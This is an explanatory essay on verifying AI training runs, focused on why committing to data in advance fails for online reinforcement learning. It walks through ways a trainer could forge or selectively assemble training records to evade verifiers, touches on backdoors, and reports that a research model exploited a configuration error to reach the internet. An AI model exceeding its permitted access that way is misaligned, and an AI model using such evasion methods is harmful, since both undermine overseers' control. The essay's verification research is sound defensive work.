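# Verifying training in online reinforcement learning, where the data cannot be fixed in advance

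## How a training run is checked and how online reinforcement learning makes its data

Training verification means establishing which data, settings and amount of computation a developer used to make an AI model. The developer, called the trainer, has to prove what it did, and a verifier, such as a regulator, another state or an auditor, checks its claims. The models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and nobody can tell just by reading the finished weights which data produced them. The verifier therefore needs a record of the training run and a way to tell whether the record is genuine.

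Inventing a training record is harder if the trainer has to fix its data before training starts, in a form it cannot change later. This works when the dataset already exists, but in online reinforcement learning the model produces outputs during the run, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the scored outputs become the training data. Two 2023 papers proposed fixing the data in advance for large training runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found it "not obvious" how to extend the idea to online reinforcement learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, excluded it from their protocol because nobody knows the data beforehand. Researchers have since proposed substitutes, such as fixing the procedure instead of the data, recording each batch as it appears, or repeating parts of the computation. So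 far, each solves only part of the problem.

### Pauses on the company's word

The gap became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI announced pauses of its own reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, says the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. Neither post describes any way for an outsider to confirm that the runs had stopped. In September OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites a company statement for the length of that pause and its end on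 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had not verified the security fixes OpenAI reported to them. In November OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to checkpoints, source code and training data, with METR concentrating on the largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Evaluators who can read a company's records must still find out whether those records are true and complete.

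States that agreed on a pause would face the same difficulty with less goodwill. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of checks they might use. Inference-only verification checks that the monitored chips only run permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Records of permitted runs matter even under a ban, because in Shavit's scheme a trainer proves that no forbidden run happened partly by proving what the chips did instead. Inspectors sample chips, and the trainer must supply a believable record for every training run that left traces on them, including small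 runs.

### The record and what fixes it

The record, called the training transcript, contains the training data in the order of use, the code and settings, the random seeds, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the trainer saved during the run. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model of 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gives 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Shavit points out that many training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and that a checkpoint must include those averages for someone to continue the run as it originally went.

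Both 2023 papers assume a trainer that is willing to break the rules, but only if it expects not to be caught. Cryptographers call this a "covert adversary". The assumption makes the verifier's job much easier, because a good chance of detection is enough to deter the trainer. If a trainer has falsified a tenth of the segments in a long run and the verifier re-runs 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.9 to the power of 30, about 4 per cent. If the trainer has falsified only one segment in a thousand, the same 30 checks have about a 3 per cent chance of finding a falsified segment. Sampling therefore deters widespread falsification much better than it deters small amounts.

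A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. By publishing a file's hash, a trainer commits to that file without showing it. When the trainer later hands the file over, the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. To commit to a large collection, the trainer can build a Merkle tree by hashing every item, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It can then prove that one item belongs to the collection by revealing that item and one neighbouring hash per level, about 20 hashes for a million items. Choi and colleagues suggest such a tree so that the trainer need reveal only the data the verifier asks for.

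A commitment shows that the trainer had the file by the date of publication and has not altered it since, but not that the trainer used it in training. To check that, the verifier has to look at the weights.

### Proof-of-Learning

The most direct test would be to run the whole training again from the transcript. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined. Shavit adds that the trainer will not want to hand over its data and weights, that the hardware does not reproduce a long run exactly, and that a dishonest trainer might construct a second transcript that ends in the same weights.

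*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) had already described a test that needs less computation, though for other purposes. It was meant to let the owners of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to let a company that outsources training to untrusted machines check that the machines had done the work. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data points each step used, along with hashes of those data points, so that it cannot make up a dataset afterwards to fit the weights.

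The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the stated distribution. If the run started from an earlier model, the trainer must supply a proof for that model too. Reinforcement learning on a language model nearly always starts from an earlier model, so a complete proof of such a run must also cover all the training that came before it. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved in each segment and picks the segments with the largest movements in each pass through the dataset. For each one, it loads the checkpoint at the start and repeats the k steps with the recorded data.

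Jia and colleagues chose to check the segments where the weights move most because updates in honest training tend to be small, and a forger who takes shortcuts has to make a large change somewhere. With 10,000 steps per pass, a checkpoint every 100 steps and five segments to check, the verifier repeats 500 steps, or 5 per cent of the work. The trainer has to store 100 full copies of the weights for each pass. If it saves fewer, each check covers a longer stretch of training.

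Because of hardware noise the repeated segment will not land exactly on the recorded checkpoint, so the verifier accepts anything within a tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a paper on whether a trainer can disprove that it used a particular record, puts the condition compactly:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i

Here θᵢ stands for the recorded weights, xᵢ for the recorded data, g for the training procedure, d for a measure of distance and ε for the tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a relative error, which is the distance divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. If a segment moved the weights by 10 units and the repetition ended 0.2 units away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 2 per cent. The check cannot detect cheating that stays within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues concede that their protocol misses small additions of data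 and small direct changes to the weights.

Proof-of-Learning was also designed against a weaker opponent than a trainer under regulation. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop forgers who hope to use less computation than honest training requires. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), shows that the original check misses some attacks even from these forgers. A trainer under regulation has done a real run, knows the true transcript, and may, as Shavit observes, be willing to use twice the computation to hide it. Repeating a segment tests whether the reported data lead from one checkpoint to the next. A transcript that the trainer built backwards from the finished weights can pass that test, which is why Shavit, and Choi and colleagues, wanted the data fixed before the run.

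### One update of online reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing outputs. A rollout is one output or episode that the policy generates for scoring. Algorithms differ in detail, but group relative policy optimisation, a common one for language models, runs the following loop.

1. The trainer's code draws a batch of prompts, say mathematics problems, from a stored pool.
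2. The policy generates several rollouts for each prompt. It chooses every token at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights and on the text so far, so the same prompt gives different rollouts.
3. A reward function scores each rollout. It may be a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer is right, or a reward model, which is itself a trained network.
4. The code compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
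5. The code changes the weights so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Most versions limit how far one update can go.
6. The new weights replace the old ones, and the loop starts again with new prompts.

Suppose a prompt has four rollouts and only the first has the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for the first rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the first rollout an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the first rollout and mildly away from the other three.

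Each advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. If the second rollout had also earned a 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5 and the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1. Changing one score therefore changes the weight of all four rollouts in the update. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The formula also varies between programs. Some divide the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 in the original example. To repeat the update, a verifier needs to know which formula the trainer used and must have the rollouts and their rewards as well as the prompts.

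The reward function can change too. In its August post, OpenAI mentions improving the reward models in its reinforcement learning runs to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Two runs with identical prompts and starting weights but different reward models can begin with the same rollouts and then diverge, because their first updates differ and the second batch of rollouts therefore comes from different weights.

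### Where the data come from

In offline training, the full dataset exists before the first step, so the trainer can hash it and fix its order in advance. Most of a language model's early training on collected text is offline.

Offline reinforcement learning has rewards but shares this property. The trainer works from a stored set of episodes that people or some older model produced, for instance a year of customer-service conversations with ratings, and the policy learns from them without adding any of its own. Choi and colleagues exclude "online or reinforcement learning" in one breath, but the reason they give, that the data are unknown in advance, does not apply to a stored set of episodes. The obstacle is that the policy generates its own data, and the presence of a reward does not create it. (In OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* "offline" has a different meaning,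 namely without internet access. A run can be online in the sense used here on machines with no outside connection at all.)

In online reinforcement learning, the rollouts for step 1,000 come from weights that exist only after the first 999 updates, so neither the trainer nor the verifier can list them without doing the run. In practice, a trainer may also generate a large stock of rollouts, make many updates from it and then generate a new stock, or let some machines generate rollouts with weights that are a few updates old while others compute the next update. The transcript then has to state which version of the weights produced each rollout. Before any such run, the trainer can still hash its pool of prompts, scoring code, seeds and starting weights, but it cannot hash the rollouts used for the updates because they do not exist yet.

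## Why fixing the data in advance works for offline training

Precommitment means that the trainer fixes its data before it can know the weights that training will produce. Shavit and Choi and colleagues use precommitment to try to stop the trainer from working backwards from the finished weights to build a transcript.

### What a proof has to achieve

Choi and colleagues call their goal a Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol with which a trainer can convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. Suppose the trainer really trained on dataset D with settings M, saved checkpoints J along the way and finished with weights W. A false transcript names another dataset D′, with settings M′ and checkpoints J′ to go with it, and claims the same final weights. The protocol has to meet two requirements:

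Pr[verifier accepts (D, M, J, W)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr[verifier rejects (D′, M′, J′, W)] ≥ 1 − δ₂ whenever D′ ≠ D

Here δ₁ is the largest acceptable chance of rejecting an honest trainer, and δ₂ is the largest acceptable chance of believing a dishonest one. Both must be far below one half. The requirement on false transcripts covers any that a trainer could feasibly compute, however much it spends.

Read literally, the condition D′ ≠ D covers a dataset that differs by a single comma. A check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a few changed data points, so Choi and colleagues concentrate on transcripts that misstate a substantial share of the data. Under Shavit's definition of a related goal, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, a transcript counts as false only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than an agreed amount. Settings matter because a rule may concern them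 directly, for instance by limiting the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning. The definition also specifies how much time a verifier needs and how much a forger would need. Shavit leaves open how to check a transcript with little compute while ensuring that forging one provably takes a lot.

In the first version of their paper, Choi and colleagues derive two conditions from the definition. Uniqueness holds if the trainer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training, under some settings, would produce the same final weights. Faithfulness holds if the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not result from training on the reported data. In the published version, they list types of attack instead. Forging a second valid transcript breaks uniqueness. The trainer breaks faithfulness by leaving out declared data, adding undeclared data or reporting neighbouring checkpoints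 that no training connects.

Retraining a segment tests only faithfulness. It does not show whether other data would have led to the same checkpoint, so if two transcripts both pass, the verifier cannot tell which one describes what happened. The simplest false transcript that passes declares the finished weights to be the starting weights and reports no training, so it has no segments that could fail. Shavit gives a more plausible example, in which the trainer reports one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Every short run reproduces correctly, and each may stay below a limit on computation that the whole run exceeds.

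The protocol therefore has to restrict which runs count as valid. To prevent the short-runs trick, Shavit suggests that every run must start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights, and the half-trained weights of an earlier run will not match. Preventing a developer from fitting the data to the weights requires a stronger restriction. Both Choi and colleagues and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) note that published forgeries have defeated earlier schemes that relied on retraining. How serious this is depends partly on how much mismatch the verifier tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) concludes that the known forgeries do not match the true updates closely enough to escape a careful check.

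### A log entry older than the weights

Shavit's form of precommitment uses the chips that do the training.

1. Before the first step, the trainer hashes its settings and its training batches, and the chip's firmware logs the hash.
2. During training, the firmware freezes the chip at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory (a shard), and logs a hash of the copy.
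3. At a later inspection, the trainer has to produce a transcript whose data match the logged commitment and whose training leads to the logged weights.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a trainer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each one. Snapshots can still be rare, and Shavit's sample calculations assume an average of one per chip every ten days.

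Suppose the chip logs the commitment on 1 March and takes a snapshot on 11 March. To deceive the verifier, the trainer would have to commit on 1 March to a false dataset that leads to the weights of 11 March. Those weights do not exist yet, and the trainer does not know when the snapshot will come. If it writes a false dataset after 11 March, the hash will not match the one logged on 1 March. When the committed data lead to the snapshot, the obvious explanation is that the trainer used them.

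This reasoning assumes that the trainer had not already done the same run. A trainer who had secretly completed it in February would know on 1 March roughly which weights to expect, and could prepare a false dataset before committing. Shavit's wider scheme offers some protection, because the chips used in February would also hold snapshots that the trainer would have to explain, but only if the verifier knows about those chips and monitors them. The date of a commitment is therefore weaker evidence if the trainer has access to unmonitored chips.

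The verifier also sees only a shard of the model, so a trainer could try to invent a different full model that contains the same shard, together with a transcript for that model. Matching a shard by luck is practically impossible, since a shard of a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible values even at one bit per weight. Shavit suggests, without proof, that a deliberate match is about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model. The trainer would have to invent the surrounding layers, give them a believable training history, and make them pass exactly the right values into the shard at every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) keeps the same standard, requiring that the transcript be the only feasible one that leads to the observed shards.

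Committing early also forces the trainer to settle on its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will apply. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Even an imperfect set of tests may deter a trainer who cannot risk failing an unexpected one.

A public ledger can replace the chip's log. In SciCheck, a scheme for checking scientific results, a scientist posts a "blueprint" that fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure before the run that others will verify. Nguyen and colleagues point out that any such rule is hard to follow in practice, because developers rarely know the final procedure until they have tried several. A scientist who commits early may commit to something that does not work, or may keep the description so vague that it guarantees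 nothing. Their solution is to let the scientist experiment freely off the ledger and post a blueprint only for a run that is ready for checking. The ledger keeps every posted attempt, including rejected ones.

That makes sense for science, where the question is whether a stated procedure gives the stated result. It works less well for an agreement between states, because the unrecorded experiments are themselves training runs that the verifier may want to know about. They also bring back the gap from the February example, since a scientist who has already explored a configuration may roughly know what weights it produces. Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, which are far smaller than current language models.

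### A seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues found a form of precommitment that needs no clock. Training a network from scratch uses random numbers in at least two places, to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data. Computers produce these numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Normally the trainer picks the seed. Here, it has to compute the seed from the dataset:

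s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

The data points are d₁ to dₐ, H is a public cryptographic hash function, and ∘ means concatenation. The trainer hashes each data point, concatenates the hashes, appends a number s_rand, and hashes the result to get the seed. The trainer can choose s_rand freely, so that it can repeat an experiment on the same data with different random numbers. Because s_rand has 32 bits, each dataset has about 4.3 billion possible seeds.

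One public generator then uses the seed s to produce the starting weights, and another uses it to produce the order of the data. The last few data points in that order can be left out of training and used as a validation set, so the trainer also cannot hand-pick convenient examples for the verifier's comparisons. The verifier recomputes the seed, runs both generators and compares the results with the transcript. It needs only the hashes of the data points for this check, and can ask for the data themselves only where a test needs them.

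The formula creates a circular dependency for a trainer who wants to forge data. To design a training example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the trainer has to know the weights at the point when the example is used. Those weights depend on the starting weights and the order of all earlier examples. Both of these depend on the seed, which depends on the example itself, so editing the example to suit the weights also changes the weights.

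The main experiment of Choi and colleagues divided training into 18 equal segments. Suppose, for simplicity, that such a run uses 18,000 documents, 1,000 per segment. After training, the trainer wants to hide one document about breaking into computers, and declares a cooking recipe in its place. (Changing one bit of one document would have the same effect.) This changes the document's hash and therefore the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of all the documents. Each of the other 17,999 documents has only a 1 in 18 chance of landing in its old segment, so about 1,000 stay and about 17,000 move. Of the 1,000 documents that the model was actually trained on in segment 7, the false transcript places only about 56 there.

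The forgery now fails in several places. The true starting weights do not match those the new seed generates, and the verifier can check this without any training. If the trainer instead reports the newly generated starting weights followed by the true checkpoints, retraining the first segment will not reproduce the checkpoint at its end. Every later segment lists mostly the wrong documents, so retraining any of them should produce different weights. Statistical tests of what the model has just memorised can also expose the wrong order without retraining. The trainer could honestly train on the dataset with the recipe, but that would produce a different model from the one whose origin the trainer wants to hide.

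Random sampling is likely to miss a trainer who falsifies only a few segments. But because of the seed, replacing even one document in the declared dataset falsifies every segment, so the verifier can detect the change by retraining any one of them.

In the example, the trainer could not find an order that resembles the old one by trying many seeds. The number of documents that stay in their old segment varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 31, so even the best of 4.3 billion tries would leave only about 1,200 of the 18,000 in place. The search might succeed with a tiny dataset, so the method needs a dataset with far too many possible orders to try. It also needs at least two checkpoints per pass through the data, because with only one segment per pass, every document would stay in its old segment whatever the order.

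Choi and colleagues conclude that if the checkpoints fit the declared order better than a random one, the declared dataset is the only one the trainer could feasibly have found from which honest training would produce those checkpoints. Unlike Shavit's log, the seed gives this protection without proof of when the trainer computed it. However, the formula covers only the data, while Shavit's commitment can also include the other settings.

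However, the dataset must be complete before the first training step, because the starting weights depend on every document in it. If engineers find 200 corrupted files halfway through and drop them, the remaining data no longer produce the seed used to start the run. Choi and colleagues do allow a new seed for each large dataset when several arrive in sequence.

### The assumptions behind it

The claim that one changed bit reshuffles everything depends on modeling H as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. Under this assumption, a trainer looking for two seeds with similar starting weights or similar orders can do no better than guess and check. No real function is a random oracle, and Choi and colleagues leave it to others to find a better-founded substitute. This is probably the least worrying of the assumptions. Cryptographers often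 reason with random oracles, and a trainer could exploit the difference between H and a random oracle only by finding a usable pattern in the output of a standard hash function.

The argument about starting weights is weaker, because regenerating them from a seed helps only if different starting weights lead to different finished weights, and for some models they do not. For example, a model might have a single weight w and a training error of (w − 3)², with each step halving the distance from w to 3. Runs that start at 0 and at 10 will both be within 0.00001 of 3 after 20 steps, so the finished weight barely depends on the starting weight. Linear models in general behave like this when some setting of their weights fits the data exactly. A trainer of such a model could slightly alter the dataset, accept whatever starting weights the new seed gives, and still end up with nearly the same model.

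Larger neural networks usually do not behave like this. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a nuisance that two honest runs of the same procedure from different starting weights end in different, equally valid weights, since it means that a verifier cannot simply train its own copy and compare. For uniqueness, the same fact is an advantage. Choi and colleagues sketch why a trainer should find it hard to hit a given set of finished weights from a random start:

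1. The units in a hidden layer of a network have no natural order. If one swaps two units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly the same function, but its list of weights is different. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10 to the power of 158, such orderings.
2. Ordinary training respects these swaps. If R(W₀) stands for the result of training from starting weights W₀ on fixed data, and P for a reordering of units, then R(P(W₀)) = P(R(W₀)). Reordering before training gives the same result as reordering afterwards.
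3. The usual random starting weights are as likely to come out in one ordering as in any other. Every reordered version of the finished weights is therefore equally likely too.
4. Suppose k of these versions lie more than a distance 2r from one another. By the triangle inequality, at most one of them can lie within r of the weights the trainer wants to hit, so a random seed succeeds with a chance of at most 1/k.

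If k grows faster than any power of the number of weights, no realistic number of tries is enough. The weak point is the assumption in step 4 that the versions lie far apart. Choi and colleagues give the counterexample of a two-layer network trained on data whose labels are all zero, which always ends with every weight at zero. Reordering zeros changes nothing, so all the versions are identical. They do not work out which conditions rule out such cases, but they note that one can shuffle a finished model's units and measure the distances between the resulting versions. The sketch also assumes a fixed sequence of data and a trainer who tries seeds blindly, so it does not limit what a cleverer search could achieve. It does not apply to a run that continues from an existing model, because such a run has no random starting weights.

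The defence against made-to-measure data also has a gap, which Choi and colleagues mention in a footnote. The defence stops a trainer who needs to know the current weights to design the data, but it would not stop one whose data push the model towards a chosen target from almost any weights it might pass through. In 2023, Choi and colleagues knew of no method for making such data.

Later work shows how finely data can control weights when the starting point is known. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, and rewarded it according to how each paraphrase affected the weights of a second model trained on the paraphrases. When GPT-2, a small older language model, trained on such paraphrases, the directions of its weight changes in one 21-by-21 patch formed a QR code. The patch has only 441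 of the model's more than a hundred million weights, so the experiment did not steer the whole model to a chosen end point. The generator learned from repeated GPT-2 training runs that all began with the same published weights. A trainer who starts from scratch under the seed rule cannot prepare data this way, because every new paraphrase would change the starting weights.

The result is less reassuring for a run that continues from an existing model, because the trainer knows the starting weights before choosing any data. Only the random order could then prevent the effect. Thrush and colleagues tested their generators on articles the generators had not been trained on, so the effect does not depend on one exact set of texts, and it may well survive shuffling too.

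*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds how many data points would have produced nearly the same update as the true one. For a single update, these substitutes form a very small set, so a trainer is unlikely to find one by chance. However, a trainer with a good search method could still find one. The analysis also does not settle the case of a trainer who departs from the true path in one step and returns to it in a later one.

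### What escapes the seed

Even if all the assumptions hold, precommitment protects only what the trainer declares. Suppose the trainer declares a dataset, computes the correct seed and uses every document in the correct order, but also adds some undeclared batches. The starting weights still match, and the model still shows the expected traces of the declared data. The trainer has left out part of the true explanation of its weights, which is a failure of faithfulness. Uniqueness doesn't help, because it only guards against the trainer finding a second explanation. The verifier must again look for suspicious segments and retrain them.

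Small additions get past these checks too, so the protocol of Choi and colleagues cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Liu and Sharma (2026) make this their main objection to the approach in *Training Witnesses*. They argue that a model can show all the expected signs of the declared data and still have trained on something else, so the approach seldom detects added data. The protocol is better suited to rules about the bulk of a training run, such as its size or the general kind of data, than to a ban on particular documents.

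Choi and colleagues call the protocol "a toolkit of heuristic approaches" in the first version of their paper. In the published version, they explain that the theory of deep learning is too immature to prove the protocol secure against every possible forger. They instead test it against a range of known attacks and invite others to find new ones.

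## Why the argument fails for online reinforcement learning and learned rewards

Neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues extend precommitment to online reinforcement learning, and Choi and colleagues also exclude any scheme that trains several models together. This gap matters for Shavit's proposal because some of the rules he wants to enforce are about reinforcement learning. One example would cap a model's scores on chosen benchmarks once it has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code generation.

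Newer schemes also require the dataset to be fixed in advance. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee checks the work of a hired training provider, and the model's owner publishes the dataset and the initial model before the provider starts. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose checking large runs with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. The trainer first publishes a hash that covers the dataset. They list reinforcement learning as an open problem and expect to solve it with an "additive extension" of their design. That may work for the parts that record computations as they happen, but the opening commitment is harder to extend because it needs a dataset, which an online run does not yet have.

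Neither 2023 paper checks its premises one at a time to see which fail online. Identifying them requires inference from the papers' arguments and from recent descriptions of how developers run reinforcement learning.

### What the offline argument took for granted

The seed formula of Choi and colleagues needs every data point before the first step. An online run has only its prompts by then, and committing to them does not fix most of the training text. *DataFlex-RL* (2026), a platform for comparing ways of choosing reinforcement learning data, uses 15,000 prompts. Prompts can have up to 1,024 tokens and responses up to 8,192, so when both reach their limits the policy writes eight ninths of the text. The usual algorithms also train the policy only on the tokens it wrote. A verifier who knows all 15,000 prompts therefore still knows none of the text that the updates made more or less probable.

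The offline argument also depends on the trainer not knowing the weights when it chooses the data. In online training, the trainer knows them at every step, so the verifier loses this protection. When the trainer chooses the batch for step 1,000, for example, it already has the weights from step 999 and can compute what weights a batch would produce before committing to it.

If the trainer samples honestly, this knowledge does not help it much, because the policy writes the text. But a verifier cannot tell from a text alone that the policy wrote it. *Composition-RL* (2026), which trains models on combined mathematics problems, samples tokens from the policy's full distribution without cutting off the unlikely ones. With such settings, nearly any text has some chance of appearing as a rollout. A low probability is not suspicious in itself either. If the policy gives each token it chooses a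 probability of 0.9, a particular response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46. The verifier can compute the average probability per token and flag text that is much less likely than the policy's usual output, but a vast number of texts that the policy could have written and did not would still pass this check.

Shuffling the data gives no protection within a single update. In simplified form, the update is

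θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, η for the step size and gᵢ for the contribution of rollout i, which the code computes at the weights θₜ. A sum is the same in any order, apart from small rounding differences. Offline, shuffling helps because it moves documents to other segments, where retraining would expose them. A batch that feeds one update has only one segment, and every rollout stays in it however the trainer shuffles. This is a common arrangement. *Composition-RL* uses the same batch size for generating rollouts as for updating, and Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, likewise use each finished batch for one optimisation step.

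Giving each batch its own seed, as Choi and colleagues allow for large datasets that arrive in sequence, does not solve this. A batch of 2,048 rollouts gives the same update in any order, so a forger does not need to search through the possible orders, though there would be far too many to try.

Separate seeds might work if the trainer generated a large stock of rollouts and spread it over many updates. With 2,048 rollouts and 16 updates of 128 each, two different shuffles would almost certainly lead to different weights. The trainer would have to save checkpoints while working through the stock, as it must within each pass in offline training. It would also have to accept what *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls policy lag, the number of updates between the policy that generated a batch and the policy that learns from it. The last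 of the 16 updates would have a lag of 15. The shuffling defence therefore works best in runs with high lag, which developers try to avoid because training on old rollouts can make the model worse.

The defence based on random starting weights is usually unavailable too, because reinforcement learning on a language model starts from an existing model.

### Batches that nobody could list in advance

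So far we have assumed that the trainer generates a batch of rollouts, scores it and uses all of it. Actual procedures are more complicated, mostly to save time. According to Yao and colleagues, a typical run spends 70 to 80 per cent of its time generating rollouts. Some rollouts are many times longer than others, so chips that finish early stand idle until the longest ones are complete.

One remedy is the partial rollout. The trainer's code starts the update once enough rollouts have finished, pauses the unfinished ones and resumes them afterwards with the new weights. The policies at steps 997, 998 and 999 may therefore write the beginning, middle and end of the same rollout. *RollVerify* adds a quality check (the name does not refer to outside verifiers). After each update, the code measures how much the probability of every token in an unfinished rollout has changed. It cuts the rollout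 where the change first exceeds a threshold, and the newer policy writes a new ending.

For a model with 8 billion weights, Yao and colleagues report that this reduced training from 98.1 to 57.5 GPU-days, while average accuracy on four mathematics tests hardly changed (57.3 per cent before, 57.2 after). Partial rollouts without the check used even less compute, but accuracy fell to 45.9 per cent. Given savings of this size, a verifier cannot expect developers to return to simple batches just to make their records neater.

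The transcript of such a run has to record which weights generated each token, where the code made its cuts and which thresholds it used. Even then, the trainer could not have predicted the batches from the prompts, weights and seeds alone, because which rollouts fill a batch depends on which finish first, and that depends partly on how fast each machine ran. Two honest runs with the same commitments could form different batches at step 1 and have different weights from then on.

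Trainers also drop rollouts for other reasons. *Composition-RL* filters out uninformative prompts during training, such as those whose rollouts all earn the same reward. Whether a prompt is informative depends on the current policy, so the set of useful prompts changes as the policy improves. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, updates the policy only on rollouts in which the agent submitted an answer within its allowed number of turns and made at least one successful tool call. This is meant to keep the policy from learning from its malformed attempts early in training.

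Finally, the record may not exist. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that trainers typically discard rollouts after using them for updates, which leaves only the final weights. Storing the text would take little space. A batch of 256 problems with eight rollouts per problem, each with at most 16,000 tokens at four bytes per token, takes up at most about 131 megabytes, so 1,000 batches take up at most about 131 gigabytes. Storing the weights takes far more space, because every batch comes from a different version of them. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 versions take up 16 terabytes.

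Trainers save far fewer versions than that. *DataFlex-RL* saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the verifier has only the first of the 100 policies that generated the rollouts in each segment. It can reconstruct the others by repeating the updates with the recorded rollouts. This confirms that the recorded rollouts lead from one checkpoint to the next, but does not show that the policies produced them. To check that too, the verifier has to repeat the generation, which takes 70 to 80 per cent of the run's time.

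### False records and selective records

A trainer can mislead a verifier about an online run in two ways. It can submit a false record, which contains rollouts that the policy never produced or rewards that the scoring procedure never gave, but is still consistent with the weights. The uniqueness requirement was meant to exclude such records. The trainer can also submit a selective record, in which every rollout and reward is genuine but was selected for a purpose the trainer did not declare.

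Without precommitment, the trainer has more room to write a false record, but the recorded rollouts still have to produce the next checkpoint, within the verifier's tolerance, and should look like text that the policy could have written. Nobody has shown how hard it is to satisfy both conditions at once for a large language model, so forging an online record may still be difficult. But the argument that it is infeasible depended mainly on precommitment, and the two 2023 papers contain no substitute for it.

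Selective records are a separate problem, because neither property in the offline definition rules them out. Such a record is faithful, since the checkpoints result from the recorded data, and it does not violate uniqueness, since the trainer has not invented a second dataset. A verifier could repeat every update, confirm that the policy generated every rollout, and still not know why the record includes these rollouts and not others.

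Selection can have this effect even when it isn't deliberate. Suppose half of a policy's correct answers are short and half are long, and the trainer's code discards rollouts that have become too old. Long rollouts take more time to finish, so the code discards more of them. The policy then learns mainly from short answers, although nobody declared brevity as a goal. If another trainer adopted the same filter to favor short answers, its record would look the same.

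In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights using partial rollouts and varied only the rule for discarding rollouts. Without a filter, the model scored 19.5 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. With the strictest filter, it scored 29.9 per cent, about the same as with ordinary training without partial rollouts (29.4 per cent). The filter improved the model, as intended. A rule with an effect this large is part of the training procedure, and a transcript that omits it leaves out one of the reasons the model turned out as it did.

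Offline trainers also select data when they filter web pages, remove duplicates and decide how much code to include, and they may have undeclared purposes in doing so. But under precommitment they have to finish selecting before the run starts, so they cannot adjust their choices in response to how the weights change. An online trainer can make a thousand such adjustments in one run, and each may be small enough to look like ordinary engineering.

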